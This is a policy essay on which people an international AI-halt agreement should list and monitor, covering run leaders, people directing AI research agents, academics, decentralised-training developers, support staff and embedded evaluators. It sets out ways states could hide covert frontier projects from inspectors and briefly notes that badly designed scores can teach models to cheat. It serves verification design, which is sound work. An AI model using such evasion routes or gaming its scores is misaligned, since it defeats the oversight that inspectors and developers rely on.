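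The leader of a failed run should normally be on the list. She may know things that no paper contains, such as which promising method becomes unstable after two months. Some runs fail because their leaders were not very good, but listing such a person only adds one unnecessary entry. Requiring success would also let companies keep leaders off the list by calling a run a failure and deleting the model. Under the suggested wording, a run that collapsed before reaching the compute threshold would not count, even if its leader had learned a lot.

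An expert who has been out of practice for five years is harder to judge. If she left five years before the agreement, the field has changed considerably since. At a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, developers can now reach the capabilities of her time with about 240 times less computation, using methods she may never have tried. If she stopped because of the agreement, her knowledge is far less outdated, since open frontier research has largely stopped too.

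An ordinary expiry rule would empty the list at the wrong time. If entries lapsed five years after a person's last run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and everyone stopped such runs in January 2028 to comply with the agreement, everyone listed for earlier work would be off the list by January 2033. A recency clause that counts back from the date the agreement takes effect would avoid this. Names would then stay on the list until a review removed them, so the agreement would need criteria for removal. The US Department of Energy never wrote such criteria for the scientists in its programme, and the Government Accountability Office criticised it for having no way to decide when someone no longer needed the programme.

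The four clauses would leave out an inventor of training methods who had never run a large cluster. Adding everyone whose method had been used in a large run would not help much, because it would cover people whose methods appear in widely known papers that any covert project could read. A project might want the inventor for her next idea, which the size of her past runs does not predict. To cover her, negotiators would have to use the agreement's rules on restricted research, which raise the separate problem of discoveries made in small experiments.

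### Titles and shared credit

CVs and credits from before the negotiations may exaggerate people's roles, because having led a famous training run helps researchers get hired. Later ones may understate those roles, because leading a run would then bring interviews and reporting duties. Logs and code history are less affected, since people created them to keep the run working. An agreement should require companies to preserve these records from the day of signature, before anyone has had much time to alter them.

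Companies could also reorganise the work to obscure who led it. One might have a vice-president approve every change, so that only one person appears to have led the work. Another might name all 300 members of a project as co-leads, which would hide the ten who made the important decisions. In both cases, inspectors could check the official roles against who wrote the changes. The words "alone or with others" cover a third arrangement, in which a committee makes every decision and each member denies having led anything.

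A developer could try to avoid the compute threshold by dividing a training run. One team might train a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP and pass it to a subsidiary, which would add the same amount and describe its work as a new project. Counting every stage of a model's training brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and covers the leaders of both teams. Inspectors would need to establish that the second model began as a copy of the first, possibly from saved copies and file-transfer logs.

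Some companies will have lost their records, or will claim they have. In those cases, the agreement could presume that everyone with permission to change the training run was one of its leaders, unless the company showed otherwise. This would give honest employers a reason to keep good records, because poor records would put more of their staff on the list. But a longer list might suit a state trying to hide a few important names among hundreds, so inspectors should still interview some of the people on it about who was in charge.

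## People who direct AI research agents

An experience threshold depends heavily on code history, which is harder to interpret once AI agents write the code. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, writing programs, running them and reacting to the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The code history of a future run might attribute a thousand changes to agents working from the account of one person, who may have typed only a paragraph of instructions.

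A definition based on engineering experience could also miss people whom a covert project would find useful:

- People who set research goals for agents choose the question, decide what would count as success, and tell the agents to carry on or start again.
- People who control access to large amounts of compute can assign thousands of chips to a job.
- People who hold the weights of a model able to do AI research can run it wherever they find chips. Weights are the model's parameters, and a copy works as well as the original.

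Suppose a statistician directs fifty agents that look for cheaper ways to train models. A cluster administrator allocates chips to the agents, and a security engineer protects the weights of the model the agents run on. None of the three people has led a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the experience threshold excludes them all. How much progress they could make without a frontier engineer depends on how much the agents can do.

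### How much of the research agents do

Anthropic has created an index to measure how much of its AI research and development is done by its model, Claude. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

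Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method. The work that Claude leads may also be the more routine part. For a personnel list, the definition of AL4 is more useful than the percentage, because it means that a person supervised each of those tasks and inspectors could ask who.

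OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That figure measures running time, not useful output. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

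High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because an agent can decide to abandon a method in one sentence but may need thousands of lines to rewrite the training code. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide what to scale up, though it has an interest in reassuring the public.

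Some engineering skills may already be becoming less scarce. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. A covert project with good agents might need far fewer of the engineers who build tools to keep a large run going.

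Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on engineering and judgement together in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was given. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and credits for renting chips. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

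The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves, debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, though the researchers had to patch one software bug. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned reasonable hypotheses after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

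Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Another limitation, according to Kirgis and colleagues, is that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions. Agents do much better at improving a fixed score, and a covert project might choose that kind of work, for example by trying to reach a given error rate with fewer chip-hours.

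Newer evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are often too high, and the two figures cover different periods, but the gap between them may mean that compute or human judgement limits how much agents can speed up the research as a whole.

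METR found that people remain in control, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

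### Would a covert project still need experts?

Scher argues that automation could remove the need for human experts. Most AI research now requires people to think of ideas and write code, and chips to run the experiments. Once a model can do the people's share, he writes, "only compute is needed", and anyone with the weights could make more copies of the model.

Scher also says that a project would need the weights of a capable enough model. It might steal them, as he doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state, or download them if a developer had published such a model. A host state with a frontier developer on its territory could order the company to hand them over. In any of these cases, the project could begin without recruiting anyone on the list, so watching for disappearances among listed people would not expose it.

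The evidence doesn't yet support the claim that a project could do without people altogether. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still direct the work, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed mainly because of poor judgement. But even agents that need supervision would reduce the number of recruits. If a project would take P people without agents, and agents can do a share s of the work, then roughly

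people needed = P × (1 − s)

A project that once needed 100 people would need 20 if agents did 80 per cent of the work, and five if they did 95 per cent. Real teams don't shrink in exact proportion, because one person may not have all the knowledge that the remaining work requires. Inspectors would still have fewer disappearances to notice, and each one would be more significant until agents could do all the work.

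The remaining five people might not be on the list either. The reviewers who found the flaws in the agents' papers worked at the University of Toronto and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Many more people have that kind of research judgement than have led a frontier-scale run. But neither question in the experiment tested the ability to predict what will work at scale. That ability is rarer, and a project aiming well beyond the old frontier would probably still need it.

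How useful a list of experts would be also depends partly on when an agreement takes effect, because a halt would slow the improvement of agents. If the halt came while agents still needed close supervision, a covert project might seek human experts for many years, but a list might never be much use if agents could already run whole projects. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it intends even that system to work under human supervision.

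### Coverage by skill, authority or access

No published proposal contains clauses for these new groups. The table gives one possible wording for each, alongside the experience threshold.

| Basis | Possible wording: a person who... | Best record | When coverage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | led a run above the experience threshold | Code history and cluster logs | After a review |
| Authority | sets or approves goals for agents that use more than a fixed amount of compute to study how to train general-purpose models | Instructions given to agents, and their logs | When the person gives up the role |
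| Access to compute | can assign a large cluster to a job, or alter its records, without a second person's approval | Cluster permissions | When the permission ends |
| Access to weights | can copy the weights of a model able to do AI research out of the developer's secure systems | Security permissions and file-transfer logs | Some years after the permission ends |

The authority clause needs a compute figure because almost everyone in a frontier company's research department now directs agents. OpenAI's median researcher uses them daily, and in August Anthropic had about 30,000 running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Agents can start other agents, so inspectors would have to trace the work back to the person who set the original goal. The companies could probably provide the records. At Anthropic, for instance, an automated monitor checks every action these agents take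 before it takes effect. The words "or approves" stop a research director from avoiding coverage by having an assistant type the instructions.

It is unclear how much technical skill a person needs to direct agents well. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, from about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether someone without formal coding experience could direct it through complex technical work, but says it doesn't yet have a full answer. If such people can direct agents in frontier research, more and more of those in charge of that research will have no engineering record, and an experience threshold will miss them.

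The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would already put all but very small clusters in monitored facilities, so inspectors could ask each facility for a short list of the people with these permissions. The list would leave out executives who approve budgets but cannot start a job.

The weights clause excludes ordinary customers, who send questions to a model but never receive its weights. It would also give companies a reason to let fewer employees copy the weights. But it cannot work for a model whose weights a developer has published, because anyone might have downloaded them.

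Someone who joins a covert project can bring their skill and perhaps a copied set of weights. They can't bring the authority and chip permissions that came with their old job, and the covert project can grant its own to anyone. An agreement should therefore use person-based coverage for people with the relevant skill or past access to weights, so that inspectors can notice if they disappear. Project-based coverage is enough for people who only have authority over agents or access to compute. Interviews with them would be valuable because the person who set the goals knows what the agents were looking for, and the cluster administrator knows which jobs ran.

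### When a list of experts should lapse

Negotiators could end skill-based coverage on a fixed date, but they would have to guess when agents will make experts unnecessary. They could instead tie it to the abilities of AI systems, which fits the list's purpose better but requires the parties to agree on a measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the later assessment and said that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If reviewers with access to private data can't be sure, rival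 governments will find it even harder to agree. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

A list needs a measurement of how much better experienced people do with agents than inexperienced people do with the same agents. If there is little difference, a covert project has no reason to recruit anyone on the list. None of the measurements above quite shows this. Anthropic's index estimates how much work agents lead, and Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents could do almost alone.

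A verification body could test this by giving two teams the same agents, chips and unpublished research problem, with an experienced frontier researcher leading only one of them. Outside experts would grade the results without knowing which team had produced them. The body could avoid creating new restricted research by drawing the problems from methods that companies had developed before the agreement and kept secret. The test would need many problems to be convincing, and it could provide little evidence about judgement at full scale unless the parties permitted very large runs.

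Even a clear result would not justify ending coverage everywhere, because agents can replace experts only in projects that have access to them. Scher suggests limiting the spread of agents through better security and restricting chips to running approved models. If those measures worked, a country without a frontier developer would still need human experts for a covert project. The United States and China already have developers with the most capable weights, so the case for dropping the list would be strongest there. But other countries would be unlikely to accept an agreement that lifted coverage from the two leading AI powers first.

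A regular review, perhaps every year, would be safer than automatic expiry. It could begin by removing engineers whose work agents have clearly taken over, while keeping people who have chosen methods for large runs. A state planning to cheat would have reason to exaggerate what agents can do, so the verification body should run its own tests before removing anyone.

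## Academics and open-source developers

An experience threshold would miss inventors who have never run a large cluster, many of whom work at universities or on open-source software. A few of their ideas could be very useful to a covert project, but there are a great many of these researchers, and most could never build a frontier model.

### Cheap experiments behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Researchers have found many valuable methods with very little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including some inherited from the companies' earlier models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. He needed both measures because some innovations take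 few operations but many chips. For instance, testing a new way of splitting a model among chips may take only a few training steps, but on hundreds of chips.

Barnett then worked out how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half, as would a limit of around 10²¹ FLOP in total, the amount used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in less than four days. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

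But the two halves overlap only partly. In Barnett's full table, 18 of the 36 innovations took no more than 10²¹ FLOP, but researchers tested six of those 18 on hardware faster than eight H100s. Only 11 are known to have met both limits. Barnett found hardware figures for just 23 innovations, and 12 of the other 13 came from companies, which may not want to reveal what hardware they own.

The table marks seven of the 36 innovations as academic. The other 29, including the transformer, came from industry. Five of the seven met both limits, including FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in the transformer, and AdamW, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). The table is therefore better evidence for monitoring small experiments than universities.

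The sample also leaves out a lot of work. Barnett counted only the successful experiments that reached the final paper, not the failures, the earlier research or the later tests at scale. He excluded post-training and had no access to methods that closed developers keep secret. But researchers with fewer chips might have managed with less compute than these experiments used.

Compute requirements are also rising. Excluding innovations that took a negligible number of operations, total operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which few university groups could afford. But Barnett thinks strict limits might push researchers towards methods that need less compute, so the trend might not continue under an agreement.

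### Training without a large data centre

Some groups are developing methods that could weaken chip monitoring. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer spreads a run over several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the computing power. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research on either type if it would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

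In ordinary training, the chips exchange far more data at every step than an internet connection can carry. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes. The participants then exchanged only the most important changes to the model, compressed by a factor of more than 146, which took about 70 seconds. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead divided a model called Pluralis-8B into seven stages. Each contributor's machine held one stage, and the software compressed the signals passed between machines about a hundredfold.

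| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Computation, at six operations per parameter per token | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Participants | At least 70 | 330 contributor nodes |
| Usual equipment | Eight or more Nvidia B200s each | Mostly consumer graphics chips |

Under the draft's limits, both runs would need approval, but neither would be banned. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so Covenant's participants would probably each own enough chips to need a monitored facility. Most of Agora's contributors own far less computing power, but the draft lets people keep small numbers of chips at home only if they don't link them into a larger cluster, and a decentralised run depends on linking them.

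These methods are still far behind the frontier. Covenant-72B does about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such training can keep up with the largest models. If it can, inspectors could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs by their physical traces.

The case for covering the people who design these systems is stronger than for almost anyone else outside the large companies, because a covert project could use their methods to avoid chip inspections. There are also few of them. The Agora report has 12 authors and the Covenant-72B report has nine, two of them at Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal. Scher already counts Prime Intellect, which trained an earlier model over the internet, among the established organisations that inspectors would know about.

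### Gains that depend on scale

The main technical reason for leaving most academics off the list is that they can't find out whether their ideas work on a large model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They describe the benefit of a new method by a multiplier, f(C), such that

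computation needed with the new method = C / f(C)

where C is the computation that the old method needs to reach the same performance. If f(C) is the same at every scale, a small experiment reveals the full benefit. If it grows with C, a small experiment understates what the method could do for a large developer.

Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most had made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the tested improvements, including the transformer design itself, made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before transformers.

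They then trained transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. They extended the trend to a typical large training run of 2023 and estimate that the change from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold improvement. A later correction to the balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the improvement the researchers could reconstruct.

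A university group could therefore discover a very valuable method and see only a modest gain. It would need a bigger cluster to learn how valuable the method was. Some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a group with eight chips would probably abandon them.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimates extrapolate from tiny models to runs many thousands of times larger. They also stop in 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, and the reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than the figure it was meant to explain.

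### What small groups could still contribute

The finding weakens the case for covering academics but doesn't remove it, because the person who invents a method doesn't have to be the one who tests it at scale. The transformer brought the largest scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, yet Barnett estimates that its inventors used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its advantage was also visible early, since an eightfold improvement on a tiny model is easy to notice. People running a covert project with a hidden cluster could read a paper like that, or hire its author, and run the large test themselves.

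Small experiments are a better guide to how some other methods perform at scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, with an older optimiser, and Adam's advantage did not seem to depend on scale. A covert project may therefore be able to use a university's results to estimate roughly how much a new optimiser would help. But changing the optimiser made less than a twofold difference in their tests, so one such paper would save the project some chips without advancing the frontier much.

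Past research may also be a poor guide to what people would discover during a halt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding about scale but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were building ever larger clusters. With compute capped, they would look for other kinds of methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress without more compute, since training it took about an eleventh of the chip-hours of a Llama model that performed no better. But DeepSeek had 2,048 chips, so its success is weak evidence of what a university could do.

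### The burden on lawful research

Another reason for caution is that many academics work on machine learning. The large AI conferences alone attract many thousands of people. A rule based on small amounts of hardware would not narrow the group much, because a well-funded laboratory could buy eight H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 at about $500,000 in 2025.

Most academics and open-source developers do work that the draft agreement would not restrict, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling. But a method for training medical models more efficiently may also work for general-purpose ones, and Scher concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict. If studying efficient training put researchers on a list for years, some would choose another subject. The agreement would then discourage useful work that it was not intended to restrict.

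The draft's other rules already limit academic freedom. Parties must not assist prohibited research, and the draft counts supervising, teaching and publishing as assistance. Scher and colleagues compare this with the American "born secret" doctrine, which restricts certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, even in private. American courts have never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

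Inspectors can also learn a lot about academics without a list, because academics publish their work. The IAEA collects open scientific literature as part of its safeguards work, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. This would not reveal prohibited research that people kept secret, but a list of thousands of professors would not reveal it either if inspectors had no time to interview them.

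### Exemptions in American export controls

Negotiators might copy the line that American export controls draw between open and restricted research. As of 2025, the Export Administration Regulations, the main rules for civilian technology, did not apply to published information, meaning information available to the public without limits on sharing it. They also exempted the results of fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers lost this exemption if they accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

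The Commerce Department amends these regulations often, so negotiators would have to check the current wording. Most know-how about training language models was not subject to strict export controls in 2025, so the exemptions are useful mainly as a template for a treaty.

If a personnel definition copied the export-control exemptions for published and fundamental research, it would sort people by whether they publish. A professor who published a much cheaper training method would be exempt, while a company engineer who kept the same method secret would be covered. Exempting published work makes sense for export control, since a government can't recall a published paper, but it makes less sense for a list of people, because the professor has know-how that the paper leaves out. Companies can do fundamental research too, so a developer that published its methods could claim the exemption for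 some of its best researchers.

The exemption would also fit badly with other parts of an agreement. Scher suggests review before publication. If an agreement required this, researchers subject to it might no longer count as free to publish, and would then lose the exemption.

The US "deemed export" rule treats an American organisation that gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as if it had exported the technology to that person's home country, so the organisation may need a licence. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, and the exemptions for published information and fundamental research still hold. Scher and colleagues list the rule among the existing laws the United States could use to enforce research restrictions.

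The deemed-export rule can apply to a conversation or a laboratory demonstration, so it covers know-how that nobody has written down. That feature would suit a treaty well, but sorting people by nationality would not help inspectors. The rule would cover a Chinese doctoral student in California but not an American at the next desk who had learned the same things. A state running a covert project would probably recruit its own citizens first, and its own deemed-export rule would never apply to them.

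### Four rules and five people

An agreement could select researchers by topic, access to compute, funding or affiliation. In the table below, the topic rule covers anyone who studies how to train general-purpose models more efficiently or outside monitored facilities. The compute rule covers anyone who can run experiments on more than 16 H100-equivalents. The funding rule covers anyone paid by a frontier developer or a defence ministry, and the affiliation rule covers anyone with a post at a declared developer.

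| Person | Topic | Compute | Funding | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student with a new optimiser | Yes | No, if she uses eight chips | Only if a developer or ministry pays for her work | No |
| Professor with a part-time laboratory post | Depends on the research | Yes, if the post gives him cluster access | Yes | Yes |
| Maintainer of a widely used training library | Only if the work includes new methods | Depends on how the maintainer tests the code | Depends on the employer | Depends on the employer |
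| Volunteer in a decentralised run | No | Not alone | No | No |
| Team training fully open models | Yes | Yes | Depends on the sponsor | Only if the team is a declared developer |

The doctoral student is the hardest case for a topic rule. The rule would cover her, but also everyone else in her field, and most of their optimisers will be no better than existing ones. Rules based on funding or affiliation would usually miss her, even if her idea were excellent. She could report unexpectedly good results through the draft's channel for accidental discoveries. If a developer then invited her to try the optimiser on a large cluster, the compute rule would cover her from that day.

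A professor who also works at an AI company is easier to cover, because the company's roster would include him however few days a week he worked there. His entry should record both jobs. Otherwise he could describe restricted work as university research, or pass the company's methods to students who aren't on any roster. For professors in general, funding from a developer is a weaker test than employment, because the developer might pay for a conference or a scholarship without sharing any know-how.

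An open-source maintainer may write software that runs on thousands of chips, but a covert project can simply download it. Inventing new ways to split a model among chips might justify coverage, but fixing bugs and answering users' questions would not. Inventing such methods usually requires a large cluster. Barnett's table lists about 80 H100-equivalents for fully sharded data parallelism and almost 480 for another way of combining such techniques. Companies developed both, and their rosters would normally include the people responsible.

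Volunteers contribute hardware and may know nothing about training. Agora's software assigns each new machine to a stage of the model, and it handled 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. A host state could not easily name Agora's participants or those in Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues identified the Covenant-72B participants only by numbers on a blockchain, and because these numbers can change hands, the true total may be higher than 70. An earlier volunteer project described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) admitted only approved participants, so its organisers could have supplied a list. But inspectors would learn more from knowing where the chips are than from such a list. A volunteer who lent chips to a prohibited run could still be breaking the law, even if they were not a covered person.

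Teams that train fully open models publish their code and data as well as the weights. LLM360's K2, for example, has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so an experience threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would not cover the people who led the project. An exemption for published research would probably exclude them too, although they have practised, on a smaller scale, nearly everything a covert project would need.

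Combining the topic and compute rules gives the most sensible results for these five people. It covers the open-model team's researchers and training engineers, and the professor if he works on restricted topics at the company. It leaves out the student, the volunteer and most maintainers. For decentralised runs, the compute rule should count all the machines a person's software can direct, whoever owns them. Otherwise the system's designers would escape coverage because each had only a few chips at home.

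The combined rule would still miss a student who had a brilliant idea while working with eight chips and went straight to a covert project. She would not be on the list, so it could not help inspectors notice her absence. Covering such cases would require listing every student in the field, and few of their absences would have anything to do with a covert project.

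## Managers, support staff, contractors and suppliers

A student with eight chips could help a covert project even if no large developer had heard of her. Many other people could not train a model but would find out if their employer trained one. For example, a finance officer who pays for 2,000 chips can see that the company has declared only 1,000, even if she doesn't understand what the chips do.

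A state might declare someone because she could help build a frontier model or because she would know if one were being built. Published proposals mix these reasons. Scher defines high-risk researchers by the research they are likely to do, but he would also interview "relevant officials" and suggests lie detection for public officials who probably know about covert projects. Scher and colleagues suggest that states looking for hidden chips could interview technicians who know how to build data centres. If a state declared a budget official or an electrician, it would be for what they know about a project rather than for their skill at pretraining.

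### Ability and knowledge of a project

Engineers who can run large training jobs have that ability before a covert project starts, so a state can list them in advance. Support staff such as accountants and guards learn about a project only once it has begun. Thousands of accountants could do the work a covert project needs, so a state cannot know beforehand which of them to list.

Inspectors can therefore identify witnesses in advance only at companies and sites they already know about. This is still useful, because an established developer might hide a second project behind a declared one, and the developer's support staff would see signs of the hidden project.

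| Role | Could help build a frontier model? | What they would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Only with a technical past | The purpose and budget of any large project |
| Finance officer | No | Payments for chips, electricity and unexplained salaries |
| Security officer | Rarely | Which teams work in closed areas, and who may enter |
| Recruiter | No | Which specialists the company approached |
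| Data-centre technician | Rarely | How many machines are running, and how heavily |

The clauses on experience, authority and access to weights would already cover chief executives who once led large training runs, managers who set goals for AI agents, and security engineers who can copy a model's weights. They would not cover a security officer who only issues badges.

A covert project might well want a recruiter, because recruiters know which engineers are good and which are unhappy. But the recruiter would have to approach people, and anyone who declined would be a possible witness. Inspectors could learn about these approaches from engineers already on the list, without adding recruiters to it.

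The last column of the table uses "probably" because the people running a careful project would divide information among their staff. A finance officer might see an invoice for weather-modelling servers, a technician might see a locked hall but no invoice, and neither would know about a frontier model. But if inspectors asked both of them how many chips the company had bought and installed, their answers might not match. Support staff are most useful when inspectors can question several of them about the same facts, so the employer's records need to show who worked at which site and when.

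A technician who leaves the company can still describe what she saw there. Her departure should end the state's duty to report where she works, but not the inspectors' right to interview her about her time at the company.

### Annotators and makers of training tasks

People who are not on the developer's payroll do much of the work on a frontier model. Data annotators write and rank answers, and some vendors supply experts, such as physicists or lawyers, to write difficult questions. These workers usually need only a web page that shows a task and perhaps a model's reply, and they have no reason to see the model's weights or training code. A physicist who receives hundreds of requests for problems in one specialism may guess what the developer is trying to improve, but she may not know which company ordered the problems.

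The annotation vendor holds the contracts and payment records, and the developer may have only account numbers. In that case, a host state could not produce the annotators' names from the developer's files. DeepSeek's credits for V3 show that a developer can name annotators when it knows who they are. But annotators' abilities and knowledge give inspectors little reason to follow them from job to job.

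Companies that make reinforcement-learning environments need more careful treatment. An environment is software in which a model attempts a task, together with a program that scores the attempt. For example, it might be a copy of a company's accounts containing an error for the model to find. Scher lists high-quality environments among the kinds of data that advance AI capabilities and that an agreement might have to keep from spreading.

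People who build training environments understand how to score a model's work, which is an important part of post-training because a badly designed score can teach the model to cheat. But they can deliver an environment without seeing a training run, and a covert project could buy one through another company. Inspectors would therefore want the maker's sales records more than the names of its programmers. A programmer who also adjusts the developer's training run is doing the work of a post-training researcher and should be covered like one.

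### Placed engineers and agency staff

Engineers at cloud and chip companies sometimes help with a developer's infrastructure, as Microsoft's did for GPT-4. They may have the ability to keep thousands of chips working together, and they can see whether a cluster is doing what its owner declared.

A definition based on the developer's payroll would miss cloud company staff assigned to work for the developer. The responsibility clause in the experience threshold would cover them because it depends on what people did, regardless of who paid them. To apply the clause, inspectors would need the cloud company's assignment records to identify these staff and the developer's code history to learn what they did.

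Agencies supply guards, cleaners, technicians and temporary office workers. The agency has a worker's name and pay, and the site has a record of when her badge opened a door, but often neither will have a good record of what she did inside. These workers see more than their job titles suggest, because a cleaner may enter rooms that most engineers cannot. A site log that inspectors can open during a visit is enough for these workers.

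### Outside evaluators

Evaluators are the best-documented outside workers because two leading developers began giving them internal access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for a team from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

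A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gives assessors saved versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible, depending on the evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

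All these evaluators would make excellent witnesses, but their placements alone would seldom show that they could build a frontier model, since most of them examine training without running it. Goodfire's researchers come closest to running it, because they will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. An evaluator would meet the responsibility clause by making changes to the run for a month, but not by only recommending them.

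An evaluator's employer knows which of its staff work inside a developer, and the developer's security logs record what they opened. An entry should allow several placements, because METR now works inside two competing companies. Whether someone is listed should depend on their access to internal systems, not on their employer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for evaluations and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A rule that covered everyone at Accenture who works with Anthropic could include consultants who have never seen a training run.

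The agreement's embedded auditors would also gain deep access. An auditor who spent two years reading training code might become worth recruiting, so the verification body should record where its staff are placed and, if their access was deep enough, keep track of them afterwards.

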